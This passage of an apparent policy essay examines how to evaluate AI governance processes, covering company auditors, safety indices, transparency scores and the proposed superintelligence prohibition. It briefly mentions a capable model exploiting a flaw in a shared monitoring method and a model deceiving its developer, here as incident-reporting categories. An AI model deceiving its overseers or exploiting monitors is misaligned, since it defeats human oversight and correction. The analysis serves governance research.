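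This reply is a strong argument for making developers share what they know, but not for letting them decide what happens next. The US regulates medicines on that basis. A drug company knows more than anyone about its new drug, and it has to give the Food and Drug Administration its trial results, including commercial secrets that the agency keeps confidential. The agency's own staff then decide whether the company may sell the drug. A similar arrangement for AI would let officials, but not competitors, see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

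The agency would still be at risk of capture, because it would need people who understand the evidence, and many of them would come from AI companies or hope to work there later. Waiting periods between jobs, public records of meetings and reviewers from several disciplines would reduce this risk, though waiting periods also put off good candidates. Developers could still help write the rules through public submissions that anyone can answer.

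### Auditors by the end of the year

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

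The dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so they could choose firms whose methods suit them and then encourage standards that suit those firms. A company can also usually claim to have kept a loosely worded promise. OpenAI already presents its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible even though the pilots fall short of Altman's earlier pledge.

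Financial auditing had the same weakness before Enron. Company managers in effect chose their own auditors, and the profession largely supervised itself. In 2002 Congress required independent directors to hire the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a board to inspect auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and oversees its work. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the members had too much protection from dismissal. The commission could remove them only for serious wrongdoing, and the president could not freely remove the commissioners, so no elected official could be held responsible for the board.

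Under the system that Congress and the court created, an auditor checks the company, the board inspects the auditor, the commission oversees the board, and the commission answers to the president, who answers to voters. Each of these checks can fail, and company accounts still contain frauds. But an auditor who is lenient with a client now risks trouble with a body that the client does not pay and cannot dismiss. The auditors that AI companies hire this month will face no such risk under a voluntary accord, unless the government or Congress adds one.

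## How to tell whether a decision process is any good

A year from now, people will want to know whether the auditors that six AI companies are hiring this month have made AI safer. If nothing terrible has happened, the companies can point to that, but a critic can reply that nothing terrible happened before they had auditors either. The critic would instead ask who picked the auditors, what they could see, and whether any company changed its plans because of them.

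The companies would be judging a process by its results (what happened after its decisions), and the critic by its features (how it makes them). People judge criminal trials mostly by features, such as an impartial jury and a lawyer for the defence, because they seldom learn for certain whether the defendant did it. DNA tests have shown that some apparently fair trials convicted innocent people, and some courts now treat eyewitnesses more cautiously, but there is no comparable test for a decision to release an AI model.

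### Features worth looking for

Five features come up in most accounts of good decision-making. Each leaves some evidence, and the evidence can mislead.

| Feature | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | People the decision affects influenced the outcome | Thousands can send comments that nobody uses |
| Competence | Decision-makers understand what they are deciding | People who understand a risk can still choose badly |
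| Openness | Outsiders can see the reasons and the data | A company can publish 200 pages and leave out the figure that matters |
| Independence | Decision-makers lose nothing by giving an unwelcome answer | A shared outlook leaves no trace in the accounts |
| Ability to correct mistakes | The body has reversed itself after new evidence | A body may also reverse itself under pressure |

The features can conflict. If a committee votes in secret, its members are freer to disagree with their employers, but the public can't see who decided what. The last row is especially hard to interpret, and Anthropic's revisions of its threshold on AI research could be evidence of a good process or a bad one.

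Competence is usually the hardest feature to check, because people tend to infer it from job titles. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose testing it directly. They worry that a company can now have AI write a coherent safety document that nobody in the company understands. Under their method, decision-makers must show that they understand four things: the decision, why they are framing it that way, the AI system in its surroundings, and the argument that it is safe. For each, they must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes 20 combinations to test. The decision-makers also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

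Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests for the decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. The idea is still attractive because a board could use it before a release, without waiting for an accident.

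### Who chooses the yardstick

Suppose an evaluator scores two bodies that might set a safety threshold. A company's expert committee gets 2 out of 10 for inclusion and 9 for competence. A citizens' assembly gets 9 for inclusion and 4 for competence. If the two features count equally, the assembly wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If competence counts for 70% of the total, the committee wins by 6.9 to 5.5. The committee wins whenever competence counts for more than about 58%, so whoever sets the weights can determine which body scores higher.

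Choosing how to weight the criteria for a good decision process, such as competence and inclusion, is also a decision about AI ethics. Someone who thinks the right to decide comes from knowing better will give competence more weight than someone who thinks it comes from including the people at risk. Letting the public vote on the weights assumes that inclusion matters most, while leaving them to experts assumes that competence does. Evaluating a decision process therefore seems to need another decision process, which somebody would also have to evaluate.

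Some comparisons don't depend on the weights, so the circularity is less damaging than it looks. A minister's friend who scores 2 for inclusion and 4 for competence scores no higher than either body on either criterion. An evaluator can reject that option without settling the dispute between experts and voters, and much of evaluation in practice consists of rejecting such options.

A more ambitious reply is to use criteria that rival views share. Rost draws six from different theories of authority: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction or shutdown, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience under stress. Rost meant them for judging proposals to let a superintelligent AI govern, but most also apply to human institutions. Rost avoids having to weight the criteria by making each one necessary, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another.

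That solution can't show which of two imperfect bodies is better, because nearly every body fails the test. Rost concedes that existing bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts don't meet all six criteria perfectly. Rival views may also agree less than they appear to. Before a proposal can meet the criterion of legitimacy, its author must specify which conception of legitimacy it relies on, and the rival views disagree about that.

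### Values for changing one's mind

Another option is to use a less demanding standard. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2023) argues that good values at the start are not enough, because designers can't foresee everything a learning system will do. He proposes "meta-values" for how the system changes over time, including reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. For example, an AI system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore one if the system develops badly.

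Van de Poel deliberately leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off this list. He thinks they matter, but what counts as fair or harmful depends on context and changes over time. The meta-values only keep the system correctable while people argue about what is fair or harmful.

He was writing about AI systems, but the idea applies naturally to institutions too. When a standards body changes a rule, it could keep the old one ready to restore, record the reason for the change, and name someone who must answer for it. People who want experts to decide and people who want voters to decide both have reason to support this, since each side expects the other to make mistakes.

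Reversibility is not neutral, though. A country that protects free speech in its constitution deliberately makes that protection hard to repeal, and someone who wants a lasting limit on dangerous AI will want that limit to be hard to repeal too. Van de Poel himself wants the meta-values built in so that a system can't discard them. He also favours letting people intervene, even at some risk of misuse. In an institution, an emergency power to suspend rules lets a regulator respond to a surprise, but it also lets a chief executive drop a safeguard when a competitor gets ahead.

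A bigger difficulty is that restoring a rule doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. Van de Poel asks only that people can reverse a system's development, and considers it unrealistic to reverse all its consequences. If a regulator wrongly lets a developer publish a model's weights, it can change the rule the next day, but thousands of people may already have copies.

The same limit applies to his proposal for responsible experimentation. He would treat the introduction of AI as an experiment on society and ask whether experimenting with a technology is acceptable, rather than whether the technology itself is. This approach suits software that sorts job applications, because a society can survive the software's errors and learn from them, but it is much less suited to a model that could help design a pathogen. Van de Poel wrote in 2023 that AI surpassing humans did not seem a realistic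 worry for the foreseeable future, and his approach is easier to accept on that assumption than it is now.

Governments could experiment with decision processes. Suppose a regulator needs 20 rules for low-risk software. It could randomly assign ten to a citizens' panel and ten to a technical committee, then compare how many rules each had to correct after two years. Twenty rules are too few for a firm conclusion, but random assignment would at least make the comparison fair.

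### Why results say so little

Without an experiment that compares decision processes, nobody can see what a different process would have done. If Europe has fewer AI accidents than the United States in 2030, the AI Act may be the reason, or Europeans may have used less AI. The models, the attackers, the number of users and how carefully people count accidents also change at the same time.

Evaluators therefore use proxies, such as test scores or the number of companies with a safety policy. A proxy becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. If a ranking gives credit for publishing a safety framework, companies will publish frameworks, and some will contain as few obligations as possible.

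Even a real improvement in safety can make the overall result worse. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion and bring everyone else $20 billion of benefits. A disaster would cost the developer $50 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. Safety research gradually lowers the chance of disaster:

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Everyone else's expected gain from release | Will the developer release it? |
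|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 billion | −$280 billion | No |
| 10% | $5 billion | −$80 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $9.5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

At a 30% risk, the developer keeps the model in the laboratory, where it harms nobody. Cutting the risk to 10% makes the model three times as safe, so the developer releases it, and everyone else can expect to lose $80 billion. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley". In this example it covers risks between 2% and 20%, where the developer gains from release but everyone else loses. A government that judged its safety programme by how safe each model was would report success throughout this range. Guest and colleagues also warn that safety work can create a false sense of security, which leads people to skip other precautions. They still think the work is very valuable if its funders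 guard against these problems.

#### What a quiet decade shows

Counting disasters is a poor substitute for proxies, because a good process and a fairly bad one will both usually have a count of zero. The same is true of strict and lenient private regulators.

Suppose a decision process leaves the same independent chance of disaster every year. If that chance is 26%, the probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ten years without a disaster therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 26%. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% at the same confidence would take about 298 years without a disaster, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is about 5%.

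| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 298 | 1% |

A decade without a disaster is still some evidence that the risk is low. Such a decade has a 90% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 1%, and a 35% chance if it is 10%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end the decade about 72% confident in the lower figure. That leaves a 28% chance that the yearly risk is 10%, which most people would find too high where safety is at stake.

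Even this is too generous for AI, because the yearly risk won't stay constant. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year as models become more capable. About 77% of societies in this position would get through the first eight years with a spotless record, then face a 25.6% risk in the ninth. The calculation would also have to start again whenever a developer rewrote its rules, which Anthropic did several times in 2026.

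Safe years aren't independent evidence either. If every developer monitors its models with the same method, and that method has a flaw that only a very capable model could exploit, then ten safe years with weaker models are more like one observation than ten.

### What the existing instruments measure

Several organisations have built tools for judging how AI companies or public processes make decisions. All of these tools can be used before a disaster happens. They mostly assess features of the decision process, and each covers different features.

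#### How much power moves

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much of a decision an authority, such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. The framework is modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone |
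| 1 | Gives advice |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the authority vetoes them under criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes |

Level 5 is democratic steering of the meta-control problem itself, and nothing in AI comes close to it. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution for Claude arguably moved from level 0 to level 1, and Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. Anthropic's decision in November that it had met its own threshold is at level 0 by the same definitions.

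The framework puts Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, an awkward result because Meta never designed the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, acknowledge this. The levels measure only how much power has moved, so the researchers add separate questions about whether the process is representative, informed, hard to manipulate and widely accepted. A process that reaches a high level but does poorly on these questions is dangerous because it binds a company to badly made decisions.

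They don't say which decisions should move up a level, but they think the case for moving one is strongest when it affects outsiders who can't opt out and the stakes justify the added burden. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release.

#### How participants were treated

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published guidelines in 2021 for evaluating citizens' assemblies and similar processes. Evaluators look at how the organisers designed the process, how members experienced the discussion, and whether the recommendations had any effect. They draw partly on questionnaires in which members report, for example, whether they had a fair chance to speak and whether the information was balanced. The guidelines also say evaluators should be independent of the organisers.

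This would catch faults that the Democracy Levels could miss, such as a biased briefing for a binding vote. It also makes it quick to judge exercises like the public constitution, whose participants never held a discussion. But members may be happy with a discussion that left out a serious risk, since they can't complain about evidence they never saw. The guidelines don't produce a ranking or a table of results to compare.

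#### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. These are the overall grades and those for two of the areas:

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
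|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Three of the four indicators behind the "governance and accountability" grades concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns the company's structure and mandate, so the grades reveal less about who controls decisions than the heading suggests. The reviewers' comments are more useful on that question. The reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group, and say it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

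The institute acknowledges most of the method's limits. It relies mainly on what companies publish, which it can't verify, so a secretive company with good practices may look careless. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its questionnaire. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside can tell how much they disagreed. Some of the reported grades are also inconsistent. The highest grade for existential safety is C− in the text but D+ in the table, and OpenAI's overall grade is C+ in the text but C in the table. The evidence stops on 3 June, before METR moved into Anthropic and OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers.

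Two of the 37 indicators are about the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered its questionnaire, and the other whether the company endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence. The second builds a contested view of AI ethics into the index, because a company that thinks the prohibition is a mistake can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute that runs the index. If every indicator within an area counted equally, the two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, which is too little to explain the ranking. Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive signed the call, still got a D in the area where signing counts.

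#### Scores for disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether a company reveals its training data. Of the 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before, though the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the new average as 40.

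Part of the fall comes from a change in the sample. Four companies were new in 2025, and their scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 pulled the average down. The other nine averaged about 50, so the newcomers explain roughly half of the drop. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy. Some of the decline is surely real, since Meta went from 60 to 31, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's choices, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

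Transparency scores show whether outsiders have anything to evaluate, and many companies give them little. A company could disclose everything about a reckless model and still score well, so the scores don't measure safety. DeepSeek, for example, scored one point higher than Meta for transparency, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded it well below Meta on safety.

### Should policy wait for evidence?

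If little can be learned from results and the instruments are this rough, a government might reasonably ask whether it knows enough to regulate AI at all, a question researchers debated in 2025. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that demanding strong evidence before acting makes governments neglect risks that are hard to study. They compared such demands to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' calls for more research, which delayed regulation for years. They argued that the first aim of AI policy should be to produce the missing evidence.

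Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in *Science* that summer. Rules based on speculation can miss the real dangers and burden useful work, and even a well-meant rule is hard to fix if nobody knows what it was supposed to achieve. They also wanted governments to use policy to generate evidence instead of waiting for it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

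The two sides therefore agree on most of what a government should do first. (Krueger was one of the seven reviewers for the safety index, and Bommasani helped write the transparency index.) They differ over what to do while the evidence is missing. For rare disasters, Casper and his colleagues have the better argument, because a government that insists on a record of harm may wait for centuries or until the harm has happened. But the more harm a precaution would do if the danger turned out to be imaginary, the stronger the evidence for it needs to be. Weak evidence is enough for a duty to report accidents, which would do little harm, but not for a ban on a technology that might cure diseases.

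Near misses would be the most useful evidence because they are more common than disasters. If one process allowed 40 a year and another 20, a single year would usually be enough to tell them apart, provided both looked equally hard for them. The new reporting laws cover only some near misses. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already occurred. A stolen model, for example, counts only if it has hurt someone. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

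### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025).

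The sentence was written for a petition, so it shouldn't be expected to be as precise as a statute. But it makes a decision depend on two measurements, so it is fair to ask how anyone would make them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the petition and also graded companies for the safety index, calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". If nobody could ever show that the conditions had been met, it would instead work as a permanent ban.

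Even the subject of the prohibition is uncertain. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". A system that beat everyone on 70 tasks out of 100 would be superintelligent by the press release's definition but not by the Statement's. Since the prohibition covers development, a regulator would also have to judge, before a system existed, whether it would be superintelligent.

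#### Measuring scientific consensus

An international panel or a group of national academies could run a survey, but it would first have to decide who counts as a scientist. Suppose 750 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers say that superintelligence can be built safely, and 40 of 100 safety specialists agree. The combined 72% would satisfy a two-thirds rule, but the specialists' 40% would not. The machine-learning researchers may know less about the dangers, and many work for companies that want to build the system. The specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

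The survey question matters as much as the sample, because scientists who agree about the size of a risk may disagree about whether it is acceptable. Following Richard Jeffrey's advice, surveyors could ask each scientist to estimate the probability of harm, and let someone with a mandate set the acceptable limit.

The scientists also couldn't base their answers on experience, since nobody can watch a superintelligence behave well for 298 years before allowing one. They would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems. Barrett and colleagues accept that at the highest levels of uncertainty an argument may have to rest on theory, but they still expect people to tie the argument to facts and show where it could be wrong. A consensus among scientists who could do this would be worth much more than a simple vote.

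#### Measuring public buy-in

The number of signatures measures neither condition, because people choose whether to sign, and even a very large count wouldn't show what everyone else thinks. The Statement's website has listed 71,390 signatures, and Rost gives a figure of more than 133,000.

The Future of Life Institute commissioned an online poll of 2,000 American adults, weighted to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but many of the 95% might be content with superintelligence under regulation.

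A further 64% opposed developing superhuman AI too soon. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) says they wanted to wait for proof, but the institute's press release refers to scientific agreement, which is a lower standard. A few days later, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that people saw both risks and benefits. That survey doesn't contradict the poll because it asked about AI in general, and people's answers depend on the question asked.

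Suppose everyone agreed on the poll question and on 60% support as the threshold for "strong" buy-in. If true support stayed at 58%, a random poll of 2,000 people would still show 60% or more about 3.5% of the time. If the prohibition ended the first time a monthly poll reached 60%, there would be about a 57% chance that sampling error alone would end it within two years. Fixing the date of the poll in advance, or requiring several results in a row, would mostly solve this. Neither would settle whose support counts, since Americans are about 4% of the people who would live with the result.

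#### What failure would look like

The prohibition could fail by ending too early, by staying in place after superintelligence has become safe, or because a government or company secretly breaks it. Only a breach would be fairly easy to recognise afterwards. If the prohibition ended and no disaster followed, the scientists might have been right or merely lucky, and nobody would find out what the world had missed if it never ended.

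Van de Poel's emphasis on reversibility favours caution here, because people can lift a prohibition later but may not be able to take back a superintelligence. How much caution it justifies depends on how much harm waiting would do. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths. About 8 billion people are alive now. Counting only them, a year's delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small from a record of past results, so a decision either way would have to rely on an argument about how the risk arises.
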